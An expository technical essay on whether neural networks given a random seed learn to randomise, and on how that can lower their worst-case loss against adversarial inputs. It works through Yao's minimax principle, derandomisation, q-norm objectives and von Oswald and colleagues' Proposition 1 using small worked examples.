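# Learned randomness as a defence against adversarial inputs

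## What it means for a model to use a random seed

A trained neural network usually computes a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. Anyone who finds an input on which it fails can therefore reuse that input. Ordinary algorithms have the same weakness, and computer scientists long ago found that random choices could remedy it for some of them. A randomised algorithm, as Karp defined it in *An introduction to randomized algorithms* (1991), receives a stream of random bits along with its input data and uses them to make choices, so two runs on the same input may end differently. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) tried this remedy on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They supplied random numbers along with the input, but left it to training whether the network used them.

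Randomisation may fail to protect a model in three ways. A randomised solution may be no better than the best fixed one. Where it is better, training may not find it. A model that does randomise may still be fooled by an attacker who has more freedom than the theory assumes.

### A memory that is too small

Von Oswald and colleagues motivate their work with a system that takes in N items, each with its own key, and must then return one of them on request. The system can store only M items, where M is smaller than N, so it must discard N − M of them before the request arrives.

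Suppose the system keeps only the first M items of a list. Someone who knows this can ask for a later item, and the system will fail every time. Keeping the last M, or every second item, only changes which requests make it fail. A rule that inspects the items before discarding any has the same weakness, because it still leaves some items out of each list, and anyone who knows the rule can work out which.

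If the system instead picks the M items at random, with every item equally likely to be chosen, each request fails with probability 1 − M/N. The system still forgets N − M items, but no request always fails. This makes it fairly reliable on every request if it has room for nearly all the items, but it still fails on most requests if it has room for only a small share.

The argument holds only if the items cannot be compressed. If they followed a pattern that let all N fit into M slots, a fixed rule could store them all and randomness would not help.

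### The model and its seed

A(x, r) is the output of a model on input x with seed r. In the memory experiment, x is the list of items together with the request. The seed is a random value unrelated to the task. Von Oswald and colleagues used ten random bits for the memory experiment and a single random number between 0 and 1 for a graph-colouring task, and in both cases they attached the seed to every input token. After training, the weights are fixed and only r changes between runs.

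A model can easily ignore its seed. If the first-layer weights on the seed are all zero, the output A(x, r) is the same for every seed r, and the model is deterministic. A model is *properly random* if its output changes with r for at least one input x.

A model is properly random if changing the seed r changes its output on at least one input, whether or not the change is useful. A model whose output probabilities move only in the fourth decimal place as r varies meets this definition, even if its final answer never changes. Proper randomness therefore means only that the seed affects the output. Assessing protection against adversarial inputs requires measuring, for each input separately, the share of seeds that give the correct answer.

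### Mixed strategies

Hold r fixed, and what remains is a deterministic function of x. A model with a seed is thus a whole collection of deterministic models, and each draw of r picks one. Karp described randomised algorithms in just this way, as probability distributions over deterministic algorithms, and borrowed the game theorists' name for such a thing: a mixed strategy. (A pure strategy is a single deterministic way of playing.)

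The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, with a loss of 1 for a defeat, ½ for a draw and 0 for a win. A player who always shows rock has a loss of 1 against anyone who has noticed, but a player who shows each hand with probability one third has an expected loss of ½ whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy.

A random player can still be exploited if the probabilities are wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player shows rock half the time and each of the other hands a quarter of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and draws a quarter, so the player's expected loss is 0.625 if a draw counts as half a loss. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tests language models against a similar opponent, a deterministic one with knowledge of the model's move probabilities.

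Game-playing programs had used noise as an input before the transformer experiments. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) describes networks that turn noise into actions, for games that may have no stable pure strategy. Without the noise input, play became deterministic and very poor. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) points out that the mix of actions in such a network is implicit in its weights. To estimate the probabilities, one has to run the network on many seeds and count the actions it produces.

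### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let L(x, A(x, r)) be the loss on input x with seed r: zero for a perfect answer, larger for a worse one. Capital letters stand for random draws, so X is an input drawn from the data and R a seed drawn from its distribution. The average loss is

E[ L(X, A(X, R)) ],

the mean over inputs and seeds together. Ordinary training reduces an estimate of this quantity on a fixed dataset. The worst-case loss is

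max over x of E[ L(x, A(x, R)) ].

Here one first takes the mean over seeds for each input separately and then looks for the input with the highest mean.

The memory example shows how much average and worst-case loss can differ. If a failed request has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and all requests are equally likely, the fixed rule and random storage both have an average loss of 1 − M/N. The worst-case loss is 1 for the fixed rule but 1 − M/N for random storage.

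### What the opponent knows, and how often he may try

The worst-case loss assumes a particular kind of opponent. It is the maximum over inputs of the mean loss over seeds, so the opponent may know the model completely, including the distribution of seeds, but must choose an input before the seed is drawn. Computer scientists call this opponent an *oblivious adversary*. Von Oswald and colleagues stress that it is a theoretical construct, not a real attacker, and that a model that does well against it does well on every input, whatever the source.

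The term "oblivious adversary" comes from the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request without knowing the later ones. In Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, this adversary chooses the whole sequence of requests in advance, knowing only the algorithm's description. The paper uses paging, a close relative of the memory problem, to show how randomness helps against this adversary. A computer has a fast cache with room for K pages and must fetch any requested page that is missing. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than about K times as many fetches as the best schedule chosen with the full sequence known. A randomised rule reduces this factor to the order of log K.

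An opponent who sees the seed before choosing the input takes all of this away. He looks up which items the memory has dropped and asks for one of them. In symbols, the maximum moves inside the mean, and the loss becomes

E[ max over x of L(x, A(x, R)) ].

Against this opponent, the model's average loss over random seeds cannot be lower than its loss with the best single seed, so the designer might as well fix that seed.

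An attacker may not need to see the seed. Ben-David and colleagues also studied adaptive adversaries, who choose each request after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The strongest of these also serves his own requests with hindsight, once the sequence is complete, and the algorithm's performance is measured against his. Against this adversary, some deterministic algorithm can match any guarantee a randomised algorithm can give, so randomisation adds no power. He doesn't know the coin tosses in advance, but the answers reveal the ones already made.

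The memory is also vulnerable if it draws its seed once and keeps it for many requests. An attacker who requests different items one after another must hit a missing one by request M + 1, because the memory holds only M items. He can then repeat that request, and it will fail every time.

Drawing a fresh seed for every request fixes that weakness but creates another, because even an unskilled attacker can resubmit the same input until the model gets it wrong. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after the way children repeat a request until a parent gives in. If a model is right on some input with probability p, it is right on all of t independent draws with probability p^t. At p = 0.99 and t = 100, that is about 37 percent.

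Lucas and colleagues compare the randomised model with a copy whose seed was drawn once and then frozen. The copy is right on the input with the same probability p. Repeating the input doesn't change its answer, so its chance of being right on all of a hundred tries is still p, and on that comparison randomness makes the model weaker.

The comparison assumes that the attacker has not fitted the input to the frozen seed. An attacker who knows the seed can search for an input that defeats that one deterministic model, and in the memory case finds one at once. With a fresh seed on each try, the attacker needs on average N/(N − M) tries to make the model fail. How well this protects the defender depends largely on how much harm a single failure does and how much effort or risk each try involves. A low failure rate on every input is poor protection when queries take few resources and carry no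 risk, and one success is valuable to the attacker.

### Seeds, imposed noise and sampled answers

Many neural networks contain randomness that is not a seed in this sense. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units, normally only during training. Randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers, makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each and returns the class predicted most often. In both methods, the designer builds the noise into the computation. The network can learn to tolerate it, but cannot recover the clean image or the missing units by setting a weight to zero.

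A random seed is supplied alongside the input and leaves the input unchanged, so a model can learn to ignore the seed without hurting its performance. Von Oswald and colleagues also distinguish randomness that is designed into a model from randomness that is learned. This distinction affects how experiments should be interpreted. A classifier with noise in its input may give varying answers because its designers added the noise. If a model that could have ignored its seed gives answers that vary with the seed in a way that lowers the loss, that is evidence that it learned to use randomness.

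The other familiar source of randomness is at the end of the computation. Many models output a probability for each possible answer, and a program then draws one. This happens too late to help the memory, because drawing from the output probabilities cannot bring back an item the system has already dropped.

Sampling at the output is also a poor way to coordinate random choices. Suppose a model must produce two bits that differ, and neither bit should be predictable. If it gives each bit a probability of one half and the program draws them separately, they match half the time. With a random bit r as its seed, the model can output r and 1 − r, which always differ, and anyone who has not seen r still has only an even chance of guessing either bit. Von Oswald and colleagues scored their seeded models on the single most probable answer, so that any variation had to come from the seed rather than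 from sampling.

The distinction is less clear in language models, because each word they sample becomes part of the input for the next. An early random word can therefore serve as a seed for everything after it. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) relies on this by prompting the model to write an arbitrary string, then use it to pick a move in rock-paper-scissors.

Without a seed or similar device, sampling word by word does not amount to a mixed strategy. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six current models play a form of matching pennies, in which one player wins more if the two choices agree and the other wins more if they differ. In equilibrium, the player who wants a match picks each action half the time, however large the prize on one of them. When Foster raised that prize to eight times the base amount, the models, reasoning before they answered, picked that action in 95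 to 99.7 percent of replies, even though their outputs were sampled throughout.

Foster then let the models request a random number between 0 and 1, which they could use or ignore. In a separate task where the models only had to choose with stated probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Results in the game were less consistent. Gemma 4, one of the six models, requested a number in 98 percent of its decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7 percent when one prize was larger. In that case it still favoured the action with the larger prize almost as strongly as it had before the number was available.

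## Why average loss and spare capacity do not reward randomness

The memory with room for M of N items has the same average loss whether it keeps a fixed selection or a random one. On any task, a randomised model never has a lower average loss than the best deterministic model it contains.

### Freezing the best seed

Take a trained model and hold its seed at one value r. Its average loss over inputs is then

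g(r) = E[ L(X, A(X, r)) ],

which is one number for each seed. If the model draws its seed at random, its average loss is the mean of these numbers, E[ g(R) ], because the seed is independent of the input. A mean is never smaller than every number that goes into it. So at least one seed r* satisfies

g(r*) ≤ E[ g(R) ],

and a model that always runs on r* does at least as well on average as one that draws a new seed each time. Computer scientists call this replacement of a randomised procedure by a deterministic one *derandomisation*.

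Researchers use this argument routinely. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) starts from an upper bound on how often any deterministic algorithm of a certain kind can succeed on random inputs. If a randomised algorithm beat that bound, at least one of its seeds would too, and freezing that seed would give a deterministic algorithm that beats the bound. That is impossible, so the bound also applies to randomised algorithms.

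A model that ignores its seed can usually match one whose seed is frozen. A frozen seed is a constant input, so it adds a constant to each layer that receives it. A network with adjustable bias terms can usually add the same constant through those terms, with its weights on the seed set to zero.

The proof shows that a good seed exists but not how to find it, and von Oswald and colleagues note that no general efficient method is known. Their memory experiment uses only ten random bits, so one could test all 1,024 possible seeds, but with a hundred bits there would be far too many to test.

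The inequality becomes an equality when every seed has the same average loss, and freezing a seed then makes no difference to that loss. If some seeds are worse than others, at least one is strictly better than the mean, so the randomised model is not optimal. A randomised model can therefore be a global optimum for average loss only if almost every one of its seeds is optimal too, as long as the network can copy any frozen seed in the way just described. The seeds may still give different outputs.

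Von Oswald and colleagues draw the more practical conclusion that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that uses its seed, and the seeded models they trained on average loss did not use it. The inequality alone doesn't prove that training must have this result.

### Yao's minimax principle

Freezing a seed is one half of a result that computer scientists trace to Andrew Yao, who published his minimax principle in 1977. In the form that von Oswald and colleagues use, it reads

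min over r of E[ L(X, A(X, r)) ] ≤ E[ L(X, A(X, R)) ] ≤ max over x of E[ L(x, A(x, R)) ].

The average loss with the best frozen seed is at most the average loss with a random seed, which is at most the worst-case loss. The first inequality is the derandomisation step. The second holds because an average over inputs cannot exceed the largest value being averaged.

Together, the two inequalities imply that a randomised model's worst-case loss is never below the average loss of its best frozen seed. Von Oswald and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that a randomised algorithm must do *worse* on some input than the best deterministic one does on average. The two losses can be equal, as they are for the memory, where both are 1 − M/N.

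Singla's lecture notes *Hardness* (2022) prove the general version, for any finite collection of deterministic algorithms and any distribution over a finite set of inputs. The proof writes the expected loss as a double sum over inputs and algorithms, swaps the order of summation, and uses the fact that a weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms. The result is mainly used to show that a problem is hard. To prove that no randomised algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below some level, it is enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm has at least that expected loss.

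The same method gives the lowest worst-case loss a memory can achieve. When all N requests are equally likely and the items are incompressible, no fixed rule has an average loss below 1 − M/N. By Yao's inequality, no randomised rule can have a worst-case loss below that figure. Choosing the stored items uniformly at random achieves exactly this loss, so it is the best possible rule against an oblivious adversary.

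*Minimax Principle*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo, objects to calling the inequality Yao's principle and describes it as the "easy (or even perhaps trivial) direction". The full principle is an equality. The best randomised algorithm has the same cost on its worst input as the best deterministic algorithm has on the hardest distribution of inputs. Yao first proved this for the average cost of randomised algorithms that never make an error. The notes add that the equality fails in some models of computation. It may also fail for a neural network of fixed size, because the network may be unable to represent the best mixture of deterministic algorithms. The case against randomness under average loss needs only the inequality, which holds even where the equality fails.

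Yao's inequality does not limit how much fixing the seed can raise the *worst-case* loss. A small example shows how large the increase can be.

### Four items and room for two

Suppose there are N = 4 items and room to store M = 2 of them, with a loss of 1 for a failed request and 0 for a correct one. A fixed rule stores items 1 and 2. Random storage picks one of the six possible pairs with equal probability. Each item is in three of the six pairs, so each request fails with probability 1/2.

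To compare the two under objectives between average and worst-case loss, let ℓᵢ be the loss on input i, averaged over seeds. For n inputs, the q-norm loss is

F = ( (ℓ₁^q + … + ℓₙ^q) / n )^(1/q).

At q = 1 this norm is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the largest ℓᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues took the idea from *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021), which applies the norm to the possible perturbations of a single input. In that setting, q = 1 gives the average loss under random perturbations and, if the loss is smooth, an infinite q gives the loss under the worst perturbation. Von Oswald and colleagues instead apply the norm across the inputs in a dataset.

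The figures in the table are calculated from these definitions, not measured in an experiment. The middle row adds a partly random rule that always keeps item 1 and picks one of the other three at random.

| Storage rule | Loss on items 1 to 4 | q = 1 (average) | q = 2 | q = 16 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep items 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Keep item 1 and a random other | 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
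| Keep a random pair | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three rules have an average loss of 0.5, because every seed leaves out two of the four items. The fixed rule's q-norm loss is 0.5^(1/q), which rises towards 1 as q grows, while the random pair's stays at 0.5. No rule can get below 0.5 at any q, because the q-norm of a set of losses is never below their mean. For q above 1, the two are equal only if all the losses are the same.

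Training moves in small steps, so the effect of small changes to the fixed rule also matters. Suppose the memory keeps items 1 and 2 with probability 1 − ε and items 3 and 4 with probability ε. The four losses are ε, ε, 1 − ε and 1 − ε. Their average is 0.5 for every ε, so training on average loss does not push ε up or down. The 2-norm loss is 0.71 at ε = 0, 0.64 at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = ½, so even a small amount of randomness lowers it. A real network may be unable to adjust ε this smoothly.

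The gradient of the q-norm loss explains the difference. Differentiating F with respect to the model's parameters gives

∇F = F^(1−q) · ( ℓ₁^(q−1) ∇ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ^(q−1) ∇ℓₙ ) / n.

Each input therefore counts in proportion to its loss raised to the power q − 1. All inputs count equally at q = 1. If one input has a loss of 0.5 and another a loss of 0.1, the first counts five times as much at q = 2 and about 30 billion times as much at q = 16.

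Under the fixed rule, items 1 and 2 have zero loss, so their weight is zero for any q above 1. Making them very slightly less reliable therefore has almost no effect on the overall loss, while the improvement on items 3 and 4 counts in full. At q = 1, the harm and the improvement cancel exactly.

### Averaging the outputs

In the memory example, each answer counts as either right or wrong. Networks usually train on a smoother loss, which can give a deterministic model a further advantage that von Oswald and colleagues do not use in their argument. This advantage comes from Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment joining any two of their points. For such a function, the value at the mean of a set of inputs is at most the mean of the values at those inputs.

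Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let Ā(x) = E[ A(x, R) ] be the model's output on input x, averaged over seeds. For any loss that is convex in the output, Jensen's inequality gives

L(x, Ā(x)) ≤ E[ L(x, A(x, R)) ] for every x.

The averaged model Ā uses no seed and is at least as good as the randomised model on every input. It is therefore at least as good on average loss, every q-norm loss and worst-case loss. The best frozen seed matches the randomised model only on average and may be far worse on particular inputs. If the loss is strictly convex, Ā is strictly better on every input where the randomised model's output varies with the seed.

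This would rule out any benefit from randomness under a convex loss if the network could always compute Ā, but often it can't. Suppose each of the four items is a single bit, and the memory holds two bits. The randomised model gives the right bit a probability of 1 if it kept the item and 0.5 if it did not. Its cross-entropy is 0 or about 0.69 respectively, so it averages about 0.35 on every item. Averaging the outputs over seeds gives the right bit a probability of 0.75 every time, with a cross-entropy of about 0.29.

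The averaged model is better on all four items, but no two-bit memory can implement it. Choosing the model's more probable value for each bit would recover the whole list. Four bits make sixteen possible lists, and a two-bit memory has only four states, so it can't distinguish all of them. Running the randomised model many times on the full list would give the average, but each run would refill the memory, which is equivalent to using a larger one.

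Limited capacity thus protects randomness in the choice of what to store, but not variation that the network could easily remove. For example, a seed might move the predicted probability of a bit up and down while the memory holds the same items. Such noise strictly raises the cross-entropy loss, and training can lower the loss by shrinking the weights on the seed. This is a stronger reason than derandomisation to expect a seeded model to become deterministic under ordinary training.

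Jensen's inequality also doesn't cover non-convex losses, such as the one von Oswald and colleagues used to train on their graph-colouring task. The network must give neighbouring points in a ring different colours, just as the two bits had to differ, and the loss adds up the probability that each neighbouring pair gets the same colour. A seed that swaps red and blue on both points at once keeps the loss at zero. But if the network averages its outputs over seeds, the two colours become independent and match half the time. Fixing the seed at any value also keeps the loss at zero.

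### Enough capacity for every input

Von Oswald and colleagues point out that there is no incentive to use the seed if one deterministic setting of the network gives the best possible answer to every input. The argument holds for any loss, convex or not. Let ℓ*(x) be the lowest possible loss on input x. The deterministic model reaches ℓ*(x) on every input. A randomised model's loss is at least ℓ*(x) for each seed, and so is its mean over seeds. Average loss, q-norm loss and worst-case loss never fall when the losses on individual inputs rise, so the deterministic model is optimal for all of them.

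In the memory example this happens once all N items fit. Until then, the advantage of random storage grows with the size of the memory, because its worst-case loss is lower than that of a fixed rule by M/N. With four items, the gap is 0.25 for a memory of one, 0.5 for two and 0.75 for three, but zero for four. Randomness therefore helps most in this example when the network can store all but one item.

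Randomness may not help even when a model lacks capacity, because the model may fail on the same input whatever its seed. Von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives conditions under which mixing does help. Even when a perfect deterministic setting exists, training may not find it. Some randomised model may then improve on the solution that training reached, though none could improve on the perfect one.

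### Enough capacity for the training set

Many networks can fit every example in their training set, even though few can answer every possible input correctly. The training objective depends only on those examples, so it rewards randomness no more in a network that fits them all than in one that solves the whole task.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports this problem in models that had no seeds. Training large networks to minimise the worst loss over predefined groups in the data failed at first because the networks could fit the training data perfectly. Once the average training loss was close to zero, the worst group's was too, and errors appeared only on new data from certain groups. Combining the worst-group objective with a stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on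 one language task and two image tasks.

The same thing can happen with a q-norm loss. If every training input has zero loss for every seed, F is zero for every q, including in the worst-case limit. Losses are never negative, so no other model can score lower. An image classifier might label all its training images correctly but get a slightly altered copy of one of them wrong every time. A seeded classifier whose errors fell on different altered images for different seeds would be a harder target for an oblivious adversary. But if it also fitted the training images, its training loss would be the same, so the objective would not favour it.

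Cross-entropy complicates this a little, because it approaches zero without reaching it. While the losses are still falling, the weights ℓᵢ^(q−1) shift the emphasis towards the examples that the network fits worst. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that this leads to a different final model. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on average loss. The paper studies methods that repeatedly reweight the training examples and update the model, and finds that networks with more parameters than they need end up close to the ones that ordinary training produces. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result for inputs with more dimensions than there are training examples, where, under some further assumptions, all these methods converge to the same parameters as ordinary training.

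Training on a q-norm loss also reweights the examples at each step, so the result plausibly applies to it. The theorems concern ordinary deterministic models, so applying the result to models with seeds is an extrapolation. If it does hold for them, raising q will not make an oversized network randomise.

Von Oswald and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing tasks that their networks could not solve completely even on the training inputs. Their graph-colouring task has ten points, which can form 181,440 different rings. They trained for 300,000 steps on 256 rings per step, so each ring appeared about 420 times on average, and the training data in effect covered every possible input. The network still could not colour every ring correctly, because each point could exchange information only with its immediate neighbours, and only over two layers. The remaining failures therefore contributed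 to the training loss, where a large q gave them more weight.

If a network fits its dataset easily, designers could add altered inputs to the training objective. The norm used by Rice and colleagues does this by covering the perturbations around each training example. Random sampling estimates this norm poorly at large q, because the few perturbations with a high loss dominate the result. Even with altered inputs in the objective, randomness can help only if the network cannot fit them all with a single deterministic rule.

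### Optimal models that still use the seed

A randomised model can be optimal even when randomness brings no gain. Suppose a network is deep enough to colour every ring correctly, and it swaps red and blue whenever its seed is above ½. The swap keeps every colouring valid, so the loss is zero on every input and for every q, just as it is for the version that never swaps.

A network that only has to fit its training set could give the same outputs for every random seed on the training examples and very different outputs elsewhere. These differences might make some unseen inputs harder to exploit or cause new failures. The training loss is the same either way, so any protection would be accidental.

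Other parts of the training procedure can break such ties. Von Oswald and colleagues used weight decay in their graph-colouring runs, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Weights on the seed that don't help reduce the loss then drift towards zero. The settings they list for the memory task include no weight decay, but that task used cross-entropy, which directly penalises noise that the network could remove. Either mechanism could make a network ignore its seed under average loss, but Yao's inequality would hold even if the network kept using it.

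## What a worst-case objective guarantees at its global optimum

A randomised model can achieve a strictly lower worst-case loss than every deterministic model that the same network can represent. Von Oswald and colleagues give conditions for this in their Proposition 1. Randomness has no such advantage under average loss, because fixing the model's random seed at some value always gives a deterministic model that does at least as well.

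### The conditions of Proposition 1

Let θ stand for the network's weights. Fixing both the weights and the seed leaves one deterministic model, and the lowest worst-case loss that any such model can reach is

V = min over θ and r of max over x of L(x, A(x, r)),

where A depends on θ. The proposition assumes that the inputs form a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one, and that the loss is continuous. In effect, the loss must change smoothly enough with the input to have no jumps. Any finite set of inputs meets both requirements automatically.

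The proposition also needs one setting of the weights, θ*, and a list of seeds r₁, …, r_k with these properties:

- With every seed on the list, θ* has a worst-case loss of exactly V.
- No input is a worst input for all the seeds on the list.

Some randomised model then has a worst-case loss strictly below V. A model whose output does not depend on its seed is deterministic, so its worst-case loss is at least V and it cannot be a global optimum.

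Suppose there are four inputs, each with a loss of 0 or 1, and no setting of the weights gets all four right. Depending on the seed, the network acts either as a generalist, which is wrong only on input 4, or as a specialist, which is right only on input 4. Any model that gets even one input wrong has a worst-case loss of 1, so V = 1. But exactly one of these two is wrong on each input, so if a fair coin decides between them, the network is wrong on each input half the time and the worst-case loss is 0.5.

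The specialist looks useless if judged by average loss, because its average is 0.75 and the generalist's is 0.25. Adding the specialist raises the average loss to 0.5. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise do not expect training on worst-case loss to give a better average than training on average loss.

The conditions are simple to check when every loss is either 0 or 1. If no perfect model exists, every deterministic model has V = 1. The only other requirement is that one set of weights can produce a collection of behaviours such that, for every input, at least one behaviour is correct. If there are k such behaviours, all equally likely, each input fails with probability at most 1 − 1/k.

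### The proof

Let the seed take each value on the list with probability 1/k. On any input x, the model's mean loss is

( L(x, A(x, r₁)) + … + L(x, A(x, r_k)) ) / k.

None of these k losses exceeds V, because V is the largest loss for each seed. Their mean can equal V only if all of them do. An input where that happened would be a worst input for all the listed seeds, which the conditions rule out. So the mean loss is below V on every input.

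With infinitely many inputs, the mean losses could all be below V and still come arbitrarily close to it. Compactness and continuity rule this out, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum at some point, so the largest mean loss is also below V.

The printed proof uses "inf", the symbol for the lowest value, where it should use "max". Read literally, it would show only that the randomised model beats V on its easiest input. Its last line equates the worst-case loss with an infimum, although the paper defines that loss as a maximum. Replacing "inf" with "max" throughout repairs the proof, so the proposition still holds.

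A less obvious gap is that the proof uses a seed distribution chosen for the purpose, uniform over the list, whereas the experiments fix the distribution beforehand. The argument works for any positive probabilities on the listed seeds, provided that any other seeds the model might receive don't invalidate the result. If the seed is a random number between 0 and 1, each single value has probability zero, so the network would have to learn a rule such as "act as the generalist below ½ and as the specialist above it". A network with spare capacity can probably learn such a rule, but the proposition does not cover that step.

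### Sufficient but not necessary

Mixing can help even when the conditions fail. Suppose a network can represent only three deterministic models, with these losses on two inputs:

| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong on input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong on input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of the last two, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

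The best single model is the mediocre one, so V = 0.6. No other model reaches V, and both inputs are worst inputs for the mediocre model, so no list of seeds can satisfy Proposition 1. Mixing the other two models still gives 0.5.

The proposition considers only models that are individually the best, but a good mixture may consist of models that are poor on their own. In this example, a designer who trained several networks separately, each to minimise worst-case loss, would get several copies of the mediocre model and gain nothing by choosing among them at random.

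When there are finitely many models and inputs and every mixture is allowed, the equality form of Yao's principle gives an exact test. Mixing beats V if and only if, for every distribution over the inputs, some single model has an average loss below V. In the table, a model that is wrong on one input has an average loss equal to that input's probability. One of the two inputs always has a probability of at most 0.5, so the model that is wrong on that input has an average loss of at most 0.5, which is below 0.6.

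### What the proposition leaves open

The gain from mixing models can be tiny. If V = 1 and two models have losses of (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) on two inputs, mixing them equally lowers the worst-case loss only from 1 to 0.995.

The number of deterministic models in a mixture also limits how much randomness can help. In a mixture of k models, at least one has a probability of 1/k or more, and that model has a loss of at least V on some input. Losses are never negative, so the mixture's worst-case loss is at least V/k. Mixing two models, for example, can at best halve the worst-case loss. If a memory has room for all but one of N items, it must randomise over at least N different selections of items to reduce its failure rate on every request to 1/N.

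Training also may not find a better mixture even if one exists. If a network that has settled on the mediocre model starts to act, on a few seeds, like the model that is wrong on input 1, its loss on that input rises above 0.6, and so does the worst-case loss. The change lowers the worst-case loss only if the network also starts to act like the model that is wrong on input 2 on other seeds. Training on the exact maximum could therefore stop at 0.6, even though shifting towards both models equally would lower the loss immediately.

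In practice, the maximum is taken over the training set. A network can have a low worst-case loss on that set and still fail on some new input with every seed. If the network fits the training set perfectly, the objective does not favour using the seed.

A single input that every model gets wrong can remove the incentive to spread failures across seeds. If a training image has a wrong label that no model in the class can reproduce, its loss is always 1. The worst-case loss is then 1 for every model, however the other failures are spread.

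### The objective used in training

Finding the worst input for a model is often hard. Von Oswald and colleagues single out language, where the inputs are discrete, and reinforcement learning, where gradients may be unavailable. They therefore mostly use the q-norm loss, which needs no search for an attack, and estimate it from n inputs and m seeds:

F̂ = ( (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/m) Σⱼ L(xᵢ, A(xᵢ, rⱼ)) ]^q )^(1/q).

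The inner sum averages the loss on one input over the seeds, and only then does the power q apply.

A finite q is in one respect more favourable to randomness than the maximum. Suppose q is finite and above 1, and two seeds both give the lowest q-norm loss that a deterministic model can reach, but their losses differ on at least one input. Mixing the seeds then strictly lowers the q-norm loss, even if they share a worst input, because the midpoint between two different points on the surface of a q-norm ball lies inside the ball.

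The impossible image is therefore less of an obstacle. Suppose there are two more inputs, and each of two seeds gets a different one wrong. A fixed seed has losses of (0, 1, 1), and an equal mixture of the two has (½, ½, 1). The worst-case loss is 1 for both, but the mixture lowers the 2-norm loss from 0.82 to 0.71.

A finite q can also help training get started. In the earlier example, the network has settled on the mediocre model. Shifting a little probability to the model that is wrong on input 1 raises the loss on input 1 by 0.4 per unit of probability and lowers the loss on input 2 by 0.6. The q-norm weights the two losses equally while they are equal, so this shift lowers the objective even without the other model. At a large q, however, the rising loss on input 1 soon dominates, so only a very small shift is worthwhile.

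The q-norm loss nevertheless has a different optimum from the worst-case loss. In the example with four inputs, let p be the probability of acting as the generalist. Inputs 1 to 3 each have a loss of 1 − p, and input 4 has a loss of p. Setting the derivative of the q-norm to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = 3^(1/(q−1)).

| q | Best p | Worst-case loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
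| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.485 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At q = 2 the best model already uses its seed, but input 4 still defeats it three times out of four.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) criticises the version of this norm that Rice and colleagues apply to perturbations. According to the paper, this version cannot be computed efficiently during training, and q is hard to choose because its value has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model.

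For a finite set of inputs, one link does exist. The input with the largest loss contributes at least its q-th power divided by n, so

largest ℓᵢ ≤ n^(1/q) · F.

With 256 inputs, the worst loss can be up to 16 times the q-norm loss at q = 2, but at most 1.74 times at q = 10 and 1.06 times at q = 100. The factor grows with the number of inputs. A continuous range of perturbations has no finite number of inputs to put into the formula, so the criticism still holds in the setting it was aimed at.

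### Why one seed per input is not enough

Von Oswald and colleagues note that F̂ is a biased estimate of the true q-norm loss. The direction of the bias matters here. At q = 2, the expected value of F̂² is the average over inputs of

ℓᵢ² + σᵢ²/m,

where σᵢ² is the variance of the loss across seeds on input i. The extra term is a penalty on losses that vary with the seed, and it grows as m shrinks.

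In the memory with room for two of four items, the fixed rule gives 0.5 for any number of seeds m. Keeping a random pair gives 0.25 + 0.25/m, which is 0.275 for ten seeds and 0.375 for two. With one seed it also gives 0.5, so random storage no longer has an advantage.

This happens for every q. Set m = 1 in the formula. As written, it uses the same seeds for all inputs, so one seed r now determines the whole expression:

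G(r) = ( (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, A(xᵢ, r))^q )^(1/q).

Over many training steps, the objective averages to E[ G(R) ]. As with average loss, some frozen seed r* does at least as well, that is, G(r*) ≤ E[ G(R) ].

If each input instead received its own seed, the same reasoning would apply to the q-th power of the objective, whose expected value is the average over inputs of E[ L(xᵢ, A(xᵢ, R))^q ]. This raises each seed's loss to the power q before averaging over seeds, whereas the true q-norm loss averages over seeds first. If every loss is 0 or 1, the power has no effect, so every q gives the same ranking of models as average loss.

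Using several seeds per input avoids this, but the freezing argument still limits how much randomness is needed. For some set of m seeds, F̂ is no higher than its expected value. A model that draws uniformly from only those m seeds has exactly this value of F̂ as its true q-norm loss. Training with 30 seeds per input, as in the memory experiment, therefore never requires more than 30 behaviours, and five random bits are enough to choose among them.

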